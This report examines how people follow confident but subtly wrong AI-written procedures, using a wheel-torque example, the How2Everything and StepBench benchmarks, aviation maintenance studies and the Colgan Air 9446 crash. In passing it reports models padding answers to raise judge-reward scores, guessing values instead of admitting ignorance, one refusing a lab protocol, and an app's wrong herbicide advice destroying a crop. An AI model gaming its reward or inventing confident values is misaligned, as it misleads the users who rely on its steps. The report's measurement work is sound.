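# How people act on confident but subtly wrong step-by-step instructions from AI models, and how to measure the harm

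## How a wrong step leads to harm

People ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how to change a wheel, clear a drain, install a program or dress a burn, and then follow the instructions. Most of the steps are right, but some are wrong in ways that a beginner cannot easily see, and beginners are the people most likely to ask. The harm from such an error depends on the text, the reader, the reader's tools and whether anything stops the mistake later. Evidence on these factors comes from aircraft maintenance, psychology experiments on checking and automation, and newer trials in which people take advice from an AI.

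How-to advice accounts for about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The HBS AI Institute at Harvard puts that paper's sample at about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure, ranks how-to advice fourth among 23 categories of use, and estimates that it amounts to tens to hundreds of millions of exchanges a day.

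The 8.5% figure probably underestimates how often people ask for steps to follow. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, explained in the newsletter forklightning that the classifier labelled single messages, using the ten before them as context, and that recipes went under another heading. Health and self-care (5.7%) and programming (4.2%) also have their own categories, and both must contain plenty of step-by-step instructions. Chang and colleagues found lower shares, 5.5% and 3.4%, in two public collections of chats, though those came from open test sites rather than a consumer product. The numbers are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports over 1 billion ChatGPT users and still lists practical guidance, the broader category that includes how-to advice, among the leading uses.

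### The wheel-nut example

A car's wheel sits on threaded studs, and the nuts hold it there by stretching the studs very slightly. The carmaker specifies the torque, or turning force, for tightening the nuts because it sets the amount of stretch. Suppose a car needs 100 newton-metres, and a chatbot's instructions for changing a wheel are correct except that they give the torque as 100 foot-pounds. One foot-pound is about 1.36 newton-metres, so a reader who follows the instructions with a torque wrench will apply about 36% too much torque.

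A wheel torque of 100 foot-pounds doesn't look odd, but the correct value for the 2016 Honda Pilot is 94 foot-pounds (127 newton-metres). Honda gave that value in a notice to dealers, *2016 Pilot Incorrect Wheel Torque Specification* (2015), because the owner's manual had a wrong one.

Suppose the instructions had recommended holding the wheel on with parcel tape. This is far more wrong, but it would hurt almost nobody, because any reader would stop there. Advice to change the "blinker fluid" falls between the two. It is a joke that works only because some new drivers would go looking for the bottle. In *Please Don't Trust ChatGPT For Car Repair Advice, Or Anything, Really*, a Jalopnik writer asked ChatGPT how to change the fluid, and ChatGPT answered that it doesn't exist and that enthusiasts use the joke to tease new drivers.

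FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, covers 447,985 Ram trucks whose manuals gave too high a torque for the wheel nuts from 2011 until May 2021. The manuals specified 140 foot-pounds, about 9% more than the corrected figure of 129 in FCA US's *Safety Recall Y36* (2021), the instructions to dealers. A wheel stud tightened to the higher torque may stretch permanently and may break much later, while the truck is moving. FCA US listed no warning signs that the driver might notice.

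The company received the earliest report that might relate to the fault in January 2012 and opened an investigation in August 2020. By May 2021 it had found 428 possibly relevant customer records, warranty claims and field reports, and knew of no accidents or injuries. A 36% error is not necessarily four times as dangerous as the one in the Ram manuals, because studs differ in how much extra torque they can withstand, and on some cars the excess might have no effect for years.

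### What counts as an error, and for whom

A *procedure* is an ordered list of steps toward a stated goal. Chang and colleagues define a *critical failure* as a fault serious enough to keep the reader from reaching that goal or to make the steps unusable. In one of their examples, a model's steps for selling a share in a jointly owned flat omitted the 30 days that the seller must wait for the co-owners to respond. If the task is to make a terracotta pot as a gift, putting a different message on the pot is not a failure.

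In the wheel-nut example, whether the instructions fail under this definition depends on how the evaluator words the goal. The reader succeeds if the goal is to get the spare on and drive away, but the same text fails if the goal is to fit the wheel to the carmaker's specification. Chang and colleagues list wrong values for critical parameters among the common failures they saw, but an evaluator who words goals loosely will miss some of the errors that matter most.

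A *subtle error* is a wrong, missing or misplaced step that looks plausible to the person reading it, so whether an error is subtle depends on the reader. OS/2 Museum's *AI Responses May Include Mistakes*, a post by a computing hobbyist, describes AI search answers about an IBM machine that never existed. The answers were detailed enough to convince a newcomer, but an expert would have spotted the discrepancies immediately.

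There are reasons to expect language models in particular to make this kind of error. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that models present invented and true content in the same fluent, often confident prose, so readers can't tell them apart by style. A wrong value can also be a real value for something else. Roberts (2025), in *Artifical Intelligence and Its Use In Specification Retrieval*, asked AI tools for the specifications of 20 engines for an engine builders' association, and many of the wrong answers appeared to be another engine's published figure. People make plausible errors too. Roberts adds that the association's own records sometimes contain a misplaced decimal point, reversed digits or a bad conversion from metric to imperial.

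*Salience* is how readily a given reader notices an error before acting. An evaluator has to measure it in a separate test, with different readers from those in the trial that uses the error. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that the error was subtle is that people missed it. Guessing an error's salience is no better. In early pilots, Chang and colleagues paid people to look for failures and gave them a reference version to compare against, yet many still overlooked indisputable failures in coherently worded text. One such text tells the reader to cut a board into five equal pieces and later to put the largest piece on top.

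### Five questions between the text and the harm

An error on the screen does nothing by itself. Whether it ends in damage depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does the procedure contain an error?
2. Does the reader notice it before acting?
3. Does the reader carry out the step?
4. Does anything catch the mistake afterwards?
5. How bad is the result?

An evaluator can attach a probability to each of the first four and a cost to the last, though the arithmetic has traps.

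Detection and adherence need to be measured separately. *Detection* means noticing that a step is wrong or doubtful, whether or not the person then does anything different. *Adherence* means carrying out the procedure as written. Suppose a driver at the roadside thinks 100 foot-pounds is a bit high but has no manual to hand, and tightens the wheel nuts to it anyway because it is raining and the other steps worked. That driver detected the error, but the nuts are still too tight. A second driver believes the number but has no torque wrench, so uses the short brace from the boot and stops when the nut feels firm. This driver did not detect the error but may well avoid overtightening the nuts. A trial that recorded only the final torque would wrongly count the first driver as fooled and the second as vigilant.

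Outside warnings can fail in the same way. Motor1 described a mechanic's video about a customer who wanted a part fitted on the advice of a parts shop and ChatGPT. The garage offered to diagnose the fault first, but the customer had the part fitted anyway, had to pay for it, and then asked ChatGPT how to tell whether the garage was running a scam. This is an anecdote told only from the mechanic's side, but it illustrates how someone can hear a doubt and still not act on it.

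*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and it is measured by what the person does. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour, not a feeling, and that trust is only one of its causes. Another is wanting to save time or effort. By that definition, the doubtful driver in the rain overrelied, but the trusting driver with the short brace did not.

*Automation bias* is giving a machine's advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss something the machine left out. A driver who normally sets the parking brake, but doesn't because the chatbot's steps omit it, shows automation bias even if the steps contain no false statement. By this definition, a novice who has no other evidence and has had good answers before may rely too much on the machine without being biased.

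In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, asked an AI app how to treat a sesame crop for weeds and insects. Reporters who read the chat log found that the plan included fomesafen, a soybean weedkiller that no one should spray on sesame (*安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎*, 凤凰网, 2026). The farmer sprayed it without noticing the mistake. The next day the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds, and the farmer lost the whole crop, 150 mu (about 10 hectares).

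The farmer was sceptical of the app at first, but after more than a year of mostly sound answers, he followed it entirely. Small print at the top of the chat warned that the output might be wrong, but the farmer said he had never noticed it. This was probably automation bias, since a local pesticide dealer could have given him the right answer, as one later gave the reporters. But his trust was based on experience, and the bad advice looked much like the good advice before it. When he challenged the app after the loss, it identified fomesafen as the cause. This hints that a pointed question beforehand might have exposed the error, although when he challenged the app he could also tell it that the crop was dead.

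*Recovery* means catching and undoing the effect of a wrong step after carrying it out. People usually do this through a *functional check*, a test of whether the finished work does what it should. The natural check for a changed wheel is to drive round the block, but that won't reveal overtightened nuts. Rechecking them with the torque wrench is worse than useless, because a wrench set too high will make the overtightened nuts seem correct. In the Ram recall, dealers needed a special gauge that slides fully over a stud only if the stud is damaged.

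A person may also find a fault but be unable to repair it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of what goes wrong when software carries out tasks for people, lists "failure goes undetected" and "no effective repair" as separate entries. Its example of an undetected failure is access-control code from the app-building tool Lovable, which let in the people it should have blocked and shipped in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

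### What a test of factual accuracy leaves out

Most tests of AI answers compare the text with a reference and count the errors. For procedures, Chang and colleagues have a second model judge whether the steps contain any critical failure. They call the resulting score a proxy for real-world correctness, not a guarantee of it. Such a score can be used to judge whether the procedure contains an error, but not to answer the other four questions.

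Two chatbots with the same accuracy score can cause different amounts of harm. If each gets one wheel change in fifty wrong, but the first does so by recommending parcel tape, which readers would recognize as a mistake, and the second by confusing units, only the second damages cars. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes but most of those left are plausible, each may do more harm on average than before, especially if readers have stopped checking after a long run of good answers. Total harm could still fall, and perhaps usually does, but an accuracy score alone can't show whether it has.

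Even the coverage of the errors themselves is incomplete. Chang and colleagues reasonably removed procedures that depend on a particular product or brand, because nobody can judge them without that context. This leaves out details such as the correct torque for one model of car.

### Why procedures differ from single answers

The steps in a procedure depend on each other, whereas a chatbot's error about a country's capital stays in one sentence. For example, a driver changing a wheel should loosen the nuts a little before jacking the car up, because a wheel off the ground turns with the wrench. If a chatbot swaps these two steps, the procedure is faulty even though each sentence is still true on its own.

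Timing can go wrong in the same way during a conversation. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) studied models guiding people through caring for a simulated wound. Asked whether to throw away the used gauze, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered yes. When it had the full procedure, it gave the same answer but also moved the person on to washing the wound, which the researchers marked as premature. Six models made this kind of mistake more often with the full procedure than without it. The two most recognisable models in the published examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old, so the finding is better evidence that the fault exists than of how common it is today. A test made of single questions would be unlikely to find this fault, because each piece of advice is medically sound.

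Some steps also cannot be undone. A driver can loosen an overtightened nut, but a stud stretched past its yield point stays stretched, and seedlings killed by spraying cannot be revived. The position of an error in the procedure therefore matters as well as its size, because a mistake just before an irreversible step leaves the least chance to catch it.

Readers can sometimes see that a step has failed, for example when a nut does not fit the stud or a program does not start. Quick feedback like this can help them correct a mistake. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played puzzle games with unknown rules, and the players later corrected 11 of the 15 wrong conclusions they had accepted. Those numbers are small, and they come from games in which every move has a visible effect and a wrong one does little harm. In the sesame field, feedback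 came within a day, which was too late to be of use. With the Ram trucks, there was almost none for years. In April 2026, nearly five years after it had corrected the number in the manuals, FCA US was still revising its instructions to dealers in *Safety Recall Y26*.

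## Counting the errors in AI-written procedures

Estimating harm starts with measuring how often the procedures are wrong. Nobody can carry out thousands of AI-written procedures to see which fail, so researchers have a model judge them against reference versions. Two tests from 2026 did this on a large scale. The best model in How2Everything wrote 68% of its procedures without a critical failure, and the best model in StepBench wrote 92% without one. The tests used different models, procedures and judges, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

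### How How2Everything works

Chang and colleagues started with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials, drawn from 14 topics such as food, health, transportation and electronics. They turned these into test items in five stages, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for all but the second:

1. The model decided whether a page contained a real sequence of steps and, if so, extracted the goal and the steps.
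2. Simple rules removed repetitive procedures and those with fewer than five or more than 15 steps.
3. The model removed procedures that nobody could judge from the text alone. Besides the brand-specific ones, these included anything that involves clicking through a website or app or typing into a terminal.
4. The model rewrote each remaining goal to be as specific as possible, and listed the tools and materials mentioned in the steps.
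5. A final check removed leftover nonsense.

This produced 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. The benchmark consists of 500 procedures from each topic, 7,000 in all, and the rest are available for training models. The benchmark leaves out most instructions for installing or configuring software because of the third stage.

The test gives a model the goal, the list of tools and materials, and the number of steps in the reference. The model must write exactly that many steps, each a single short sentence. This makes the answers easier to compare, but people who ask a chatbot how to fix a tap don't supply a parts list or a step count. The list gives away part of the answer, and the one-sentence limit may leave out details that a chatbot would normally include. The score could therefore be higher or lower than the success rate in ordinary use.

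A procedure fails if it has at least one critical failure, which can be an omission, a harmful extra action, a contradiction or severe vagueness. Many of these faults are easy to see. One model's recipe for glazed nuts failed because it left out the cooking times and whether the lid should be on, which most cooks would notice. GPT-5 failed an item about a laboratory experiment because it refused to give detailed steps, which is unhelpful but doesn't lead anyone to a wrong action. The failure rate therefore includes obvious faults and refusals as well as subtle errors.

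### How far to trust the model judge

To check the definition, Chang and colleagues had three trained annotators label 200 procedures, none of which needed specialist knowledge. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.593 for whether a procedure had a critical failure, up from 0.273 in the pilots, but only 0.307 for where the first failure was. An evaluator can therefore count faulty procedures more reliably than individual faults.

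GPT-5 agreed with the annotators' majority on 83.0% of the procedures. Using it to judge the whole benchmark costs about $15 per model tested, so Chang and colleagues trained a small open model on about 73,000 of GPT-5's judgements. The small model agreed with the annotators' majority 80.5% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so the small model is somewhat less reliable than one trained person, at least on everyday tasks. Its reliability on specialist tasks is unknown.

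The 80.5% figure reflects two kinds of mistake. The published percentages imply that the judge missed 20 of 98 faulty procedures and wrongly flagged 19 of 102 sound ones. These mistakes roughly cancel out in the measured failure rate when half of the procedures are faulty, but not when most are sound. Suppose a model writes 1,000 procedures and 100 are faulty. At the same error rates, the judge would catch about 80 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag about 168 of the other 900. It would report a failure rate of about 25%, when the true rate is 10%.

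If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate here is 19/102, or 18.6%, and the catch rate is 78/98, or 79.6%. The table shows the correction applied to four models' scores.

| Model | Judged free of critical failures | Flagged by the judge | Corrected failure rate |
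|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 32.0% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% | 35.7% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% | 43.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 58% |

The corrected figures are rough because they rest on only 200 labelled procedures and assume that the judge makes mistakes equally often on every model's writing. For GPT-5, uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone means the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%. All four models are more than a year old.

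A model's score also depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 38.5% with the trained judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Chang and colleagues rescored the leading closed models with four different judges, the scores changed but the ranking stayed the same. The benchmark is much better for ranking models than for estimating how often any of them is wrong.

Longer answers also score better. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the judge's verdict as the reward, and its score rose to 48.6% when they held its answers to the length of the references. Without that limit, the answers grew to about one and a half times the reference length and the score reached 67.0%, almost level with GPT-5. Some of the extra words may have supplied missing details, but the researchers had already found that padding a procedure without changing its content could raise its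 score. Comparisons between chatbots therefore need to control for answer length.

Longer procedures are also more likely to fail. For GPT-5, each extra step in the reference lowered the odds of a procedure with no critical failure by about 15%, so five extra steps cut them by more than half. This is unsurprising, because even a 5% chance of a critical failure at each step would ruin about a third of eight-step procedures. Failure rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the procedures were.

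### StepBench: writing a plan and checking one

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, in 81 categories that include phones and computers. The median procedure has four steps. The researchers asked models to write complete plans from the task title alone, then had a small judge model, trained much like the one in How2Everything, check the plans for critical failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 92.1% of its plans judged valid, and Gemini 3 Flash came second with 84.5%.

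In a second test, the researchers used the same procedures but replaced one step with a step from another procedure in the same category, then asked the model which step was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol found it 66.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash, the best at this task, 71.1%. In a four-step procedure, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that models write procedures better than they check them. A plan can be valid in many ways, but the checking test accepts only one answer, even if the original procedure contains another doubtful step. The planted step also belongs to a different job, so it isn't a subtle error like a wrong torque value. Models might do worse at spotting wrong values, but this test doesn't measure that. There is separate evidence on how well people do such checking.

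The 92.1% has a more serious problem. Three people labelled 200 plans to validate the judge, which wrongly flagged 15 of the 99 sound ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans even if all of them were sound, but it flagged only 7.9%. The correction formula therefore gives an impossible failure rate of about −11%. The judge must make mistakes at a different rate on GPT-5.6 Sol's plans than on the validation plans, perhaps because the writing is more polished. An evaluator would need people to label a sample of this model's plans before quoting a failure rate for it.

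Familiar material may also have raised the scores. After Rahmani and colleagues matched categories and lengths, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of valid plans was 15.7 percentage points lower on 214 wikiHow procedures published in 2026 than on older ones. The older articles may have been in its training data, but nobody has established what it was trained on, and the newer goals are also worded more briefly. Chang and colleagues tested memorisation by training two models on the source pages up to ten times. The models' scores rose by at most 3.3 and 6.1 points, so memorisation probably explains only part of the drop.

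### Repair, medical and laboratory instructions

Repair and technical work look harder than average in both benchmarks. Before its extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 59.6% on education and jobs and 43.1% on health, but only about 27% on transportation and on electronics, and 25.8% on industrial tasks. Electronics and industrial tasks remained harder after Chang and colleagues adjusted for the number of steps. In StepBench, the share of valid plans averaged 52% for cars and other vehicles and 69% for food and entertaining across all models and settings. These averages include small, weak models, so they are better evidence of which subjects are difficult than of how often a current chatbot fails.

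The medical evidence is less direct. OpenAI's HealthBench grades 5,000 health conversations against physicians' criteria, but a good grade doesn't show that a patient could follow the steps safely. The simulated wound-care study comes closer because it took timing into account.

For laboratory work, How2Everything gives an example but no error rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave steps for the item that GPT-5 refused, but it described the thermocycling programme, the sequence of temperatures that drives the reaction, too vaguely to run. An experienced technician would probably ask for the missing settings, but a student might copy them from another protocol.

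### Errors that a reference cannot reveal

Neither research team carried out the steps. The judges compare each AI-written procedure with a reference text, so their verdicts depend on the reference's quality and level of detail.

In How2Everything, GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of the reference procedures as reasonable ways to reach their goals, but this is a weak check because it had also extracted and filtered them. Rahmani and colleagues asked people whether the cleaned-up wikiHow articles kept the necessary steps in a sensible order, and a majority approved 81.5% of a sample of 200. Nearly all the articles had an expert co-author, but only 59 of the 2,920 were tagged as physically performed by wikiHow staff. The judge's instructions nevertheless describe the reference as "guaranteed to achieve the goal".

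Those instructions also tell the judge to rely as little as possible on outside knowledge, and the reference steps average only about seven words. Suppose the reference for changing a wheel is just "tighten the nuts firmly", and a chatbot's plan gives a torque in the wrong unit. The judge would have no number to check it against and would probably accept it as a helpful extra detail. If the reference contained the wrong torque, the judge might flag a plan with the right one.

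Like a reader, a judge can also miss an error because the step looks plausible. This kind of benchmark probably catches missing stages and contradictions more often than wrong values, although neither team measured this separately. For instructions with critical numbers, an evaluator should check each number against the manufacturer's manual or another primary source.

### How often models guess

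When a model doesn't have a value that a step needs, it can leave the value out, admit the gap or guess. Guessing is the most likely of the three to produce a subtle error. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions on subjects such as health, law, engineering and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

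Current models differ widely on this measure. Around the end of October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings.

A rate of 59% means that a model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not on 59% of all questions. If it answers 60% of the questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most accurate models on the test, but when it doesn't know the answer, it often gives a wrong one.

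Writing good plans and admitting ignorance also seem to be separate abilities. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best plan writer in StepBench, at its highest effort setting, and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. StepBench ran GPT-5.6 Sol without extended reasoning, so its plan-writing result and its hallucination rate come from different settings. The September rates are also not strictly comparable with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced and revised some of the questions in October.

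The guessing rate is most useful for identifying which models are likely to invent a number when they don't know the right one. An evaluator could test this directly by asking for procedures that depend on obscure specifications. The rate can't be converted into an error rate for procedures, because many steps need no obscure fact and a chatbot with web search may look up what it doesn't know.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

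Expert reviewers miss errors too, but if two of them work separately, we can estimate how many they missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two mechanics independently review the same set of AI-written repair procedures. The first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors. The second mechanic found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If the second mechanic also found half of all the errors there are, then 15 is half of the total:

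estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

That leaves about 5 errors that neither mechanic saw. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If both mechanics had found 8 of the same errors instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5, and the number neither saw would more than double to 10.5. An evaluator should therefore review enough procedures to get a large overlap, and should report a range.

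The calculation assumes that the second mechanic is no more likely to find an error the first one found than an error the first one missed. This assumption fails when some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 50 errors, 30 easy to see and 20 hard. Working separately, each mechanic finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average each finds 24 + 2 = 26 errors, and about 19.4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 26 × 26 ÷ 19.4, or about 35. The mechanics have found about 33 different errors between them, so the estimate leaves only about 2 still to be found, when the true number is about 17.

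The estimate is too low because the errors both mechanics found are almost all easy ones. Their high agreement on those makes both look thorough, and the hard errors barely affect the estimate. If neither mechanic could find any of the hard errors, the estimate would leave them out entirely. The hard errors are the subtle ones that matter most here, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

Other problems push the estimate up. If 4 of the first mechanic's 20 "errors" are acceptable variations that the second mechanic rightly ignored, the corrected total is 16 × 15 ÷ 10 = 24 instead of 30. Someone should settle disputed findings before calculating the total. Reviewers with different specialities can also inflate the total, because an electrician and a mechanic may find few of the same errors even when each is thorough in their own field.

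A model can serve as one of the reviewers, but two models are a poor pair if they were trained on the same material. The small judge in How2Everything agreed 90.5% of the time with GPT-5, whose outputs it was trained on, ten points more than it agreed with people. Treating those two as independent reviewers would make the search for errors look more complete than it was. A better pair would be one mechanic who reads the steps and another who checks every value against the workshop manual, because the manual can reveal a wrong torque value that looks reasonable.

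## What aircraft maintenance shows about errors in manuals

Aircraft technicians are probably the best-documented group of skilled people who work from imperfect instructions. American rules require them to follow the manufacturer's maintenance manual, and when an aircraft crashes after maintenance, investigators publish what each person did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts a manual as part of an aircraft's maintenance programme but doesn't approve the individual procedures in it. *Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals* (Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro, 2008) reports that manufacturers make most corrections after publication, typically because a technician ran into a problem on the job.

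### How often technicians find errors

*Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report* (Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, 2002), written for the FAA, reports 377 responses from technicians with an average of 14 years' experience. Most rated the manuals good. When asked how often they found errors, 54% answered "rarely" or "never" for the text, 63% for illustrations and 66% for diagrams. Only 12% said they had never found an error in the text.

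These answers can't be turned into an error rate, because "occasionally" might mean once a month to one technician and once a year to another. Many of the errors were also harmless. Chaparro and colleagues expected misspellings and formatting mistakes to have little effect on safety, though they noted that a typing error in a torque value could be dangerous.

Of the technicians, 18% reported that unclear or misleading procedures had led to damaged parts, 20% to a component being assembled incorrectly, and 25% to a system being adjusted or rigged incorrectly. (Rigging means setting up control cables so that the surfaces on the wings and tail move the right way and far enough.) Judging by the published charts, these figures leave out people who answered "rarely", who made up another 36% to 44% on each question. Fewer than four in ten said such a thing had never happened.

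Only 5% said an unclear manual had led to the release of an unairworthy aircraft, again not counting those who answered "rarely". Presumably the resulting mistakes were usually caught before release, although technicians can't report mistakes they never learned about.

When a procedure confused them, 78% of the technicians surveyed had asked another technician and 64% had found their own way of doing the job. Separately, 62% had done a job in a way they considered better than the manual's. About half disagreed that the manual describes the easiest way to do a procedure.

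The survey has weaknesses. Only two of the seven large-aircraft facilities that the researchers approached took part, and someone at each company handed out and collected the forms, which may have discouraged frank answers. Chaparro and colleagues were somewhat reassured by an Australian survey that asked some of the same questions. For example, 34% of the Australians and 33% of the Americans admitted that they at least occasionally chose parts without checking the catalogue. This makes it less likely that the American sample was unusual, but both groups may have underreported their lapses to a similar degree.

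An error can stay in a manual after a technician finds it. Only 45% of the technicians said they reported errors often or very often, while 53% said they did so occasionally, rarely or never. Many complained that they heard nothing back or that the manual never changed. A manufacturer that judges its manuals by the complaints it receives will therefore overestimate their quality.

### What the correction records leave out

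Rogers and colleagues studied the errors that did reach manufacturers. Two makers of business jets and two makers of commercial aircraft supplied 467 publication change requests, the forms used to request corrections to a manual. The forms contained 879 separate requests. Because the companies supplied different numbers of forms, the researchers averaged the four companies' percentages.

| What needed correcting | Average share of requests |
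|---|---|
| Procedure, such as missing steps, tests or warnings | 42.5% |
| Language, mostly unclear or incorrect statements | 29.9% |
| Technical details, such as parts, tools and tolerances | 16.5% |
| Drawings | 8.1% |

The remaining 3% came from one company and concerned which individual aircraft a procedure applied to. About half of all requests to the manufacturer were for additions, 40% for changes and 10% for deletions. Requests about tests and inspections made up 6.6% of the total, and most of those were for a check that the manual lacked. Only 0.7% concerned the order of steps.

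The 879 requests include only errors that a technician noticed and reported, and that an engineer at the manufacturer then confirmed and passed on. Errors that nobody noticed are missing from the records, and there is no count of correct procedures to compare with the faulty ones.

The records probably overrepresent errors that interrupt the work. Rogers and colleagues observe that technicians often can't carry out a procedure because some part of the aircraft is in the way and the manual doesn't mention it. Those technicians know at once that the instructions are incomplete, whereas a technician given a plausible but wrong torque value can finish the job without noticing the error. Typing and grammar mistakes made up less than half a percent of the requests, which also suggests that people mainly report what gets in their way. Using these records to estimate how common subtle errors are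 would therefore give too low a figure, for much the same reason that two reviewers underestimate the number of errors that are hard to see.

### Carrying on while unsure

Rogers and colleagues use the term *workaround* for cases where a technician knows that a procedure has a problem and relies on experience or colleagues to get the job done another way. People also take shortcuts through procedures they believe are correct, but those are not workarounds in this sense.

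McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues, in *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, studied four such organisations. Rogers and colleagues report from that work that 34% of respondents had done routine tasks differently from the documentation, most often because another method was easier or faster. Hobbs (2004), in *Latent Failures in the Hangar*, says the 34% refers to the mechanics' most recent task. If Hobbs is right, mechanics depart from the manual on roughly one job in three, but if the figure covers any past departure, departures could be rare.

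In the Australian survey, Hobbs and Williamson (2000) received 1,359 replies to 4,600 questionnaires. Rogers and colleagues cite its findings that 47% of respondents had done a procedure in a way they thought was better than the manual's, 67% said maintenance documents had misled them, and 60% had continued with an unfamiliar task while unsure they were doing it correctly. Because only about 29% responded, the true shares could be higher or lower.

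Like the doubtful driver with the torque wrench, the 60% noticed a possible problem and went ahead anyway. They had probably read the instructions, since 91% of the Australians said they rarely or never skipped the manual on an unfamiliar job.

### Colgan Air 9446

On 26 August 2003 a Beech 1900D, a small airliner operated by Colgan Air, took off from Hyannis, Massachusetts, with two pilots and no passengers. It was the aircraft's first flight after maintenance. Less than three minutes later it hit the sea, and both pilots died.

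The fault was in the elevator trim. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, and small tabs on its rear edge hold it in position so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. The pilot can move the tabs with an electric motor or by turning a wheel in the cockpit. The wheel turns a drum, from which a cable about 55 feet long runs towards the tail. If a technician routes the cable the wrong way round, turning the wheel to raise the nose will lower it.

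The *Factual Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes the maintenance. A technician replaced two actuators, the devices that move the tabs, without first removing the elevators, although the manual required it. The technician also didn't keep the cable under tension, but the manual had no instruction to do so. The cable came off its drum, jammed and kinked.

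*Crossed Cables*, an account by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the technician had learned to do the job without the removal. Colgan defended the practice as safer because it disturbed less of the control system.

Day-shift technicians then removed the drum. They left no notes for the night shift, and neither the manual nor the airline required any. That night two lead technicians fitted a new cable. The manual called for a lead wire, a line that follows the old cable out through the pulleys and guides the new one back along the same route. They thought this unnecessary and marked the topmost pulleys with a "T" instead.

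The manual's drawing showed the drum backwards, with the nose-up end of the cable leaving the rear of the drum instead of the front. The written steps were correct. The FAA concluded in *Airworthiness Directives; Raytheon Aircraft Company Beech Models 1900, 1900C, and 1900D Airplanes* (2003), an order to operators after the crash, that anyone who followed the text and looked at how the old parts had been fitted would get the right result. But the night-shift technicians had not removed the drum themselves and had no lead wire, so they had less to compare the drawing with.

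Copying the drawing was not enough to reverse the trim. The technicians also had to disregard an arrow marked "FORWARD AS INSTALLED" and cross the cable's two halves somewhere along the route. Without the crossing, the halves would not have connected, because their ends have opposite screw threads and each fits only one connector.

#### Why the inspection passed the work

The manual's section on replacing the cable contained no functional check and didn't refer to the section that had one, so the technicians devised their own test. They and a quality inspector ran the trim through its full travel several times, electrically and by hand. The inspector spent part of the test in the cockpit and part at the tail, and everyone was satisfied with the result.

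In October 2003 investigators deliberately reversed the trim on another Beech 1900D at the factory of its manufacturer, Raytheon, and ran an operational check. The fault was obvious, because the tabs moved nose-up when they turned the wheel nose-down, and when they used the electric motor the tabs moved correctly but the wheel turned backwards.

An inspector could have missed the reversal by checking only whether the tabs moved freely through their full range, because a reversed system also passes that check. Finding the fault requires comparing the direction of movement at both ends of the system, and the right direction isn't obvious, since a trim tab moves down to raise the nose. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB accepted that a reversal could go unnoticed without a detailed procedure for checking direction. The factory demonstration proves that the fault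 was detectable, but the people there knew about it beforehand, so we can't infer how many inspectors would have found it unprompted.

The pilots missed another chance to catch the error when they didn't do the checklist for the first flight of the day, which included a trim check. There is also no record that the captain mentioned the new cable to the first officer. Just after take-off the captain reported a "hot trim", apparently believing that the electric motor was running away, and told the first officer to roll the trim back. Turning the wheel nose-up drove the tabs fully nose-down. The force needed on the controls reached about 250 pounds. In six attempts to reproduce the flight in a simulator, nobody landed on a runway.

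#### What part the drawing played

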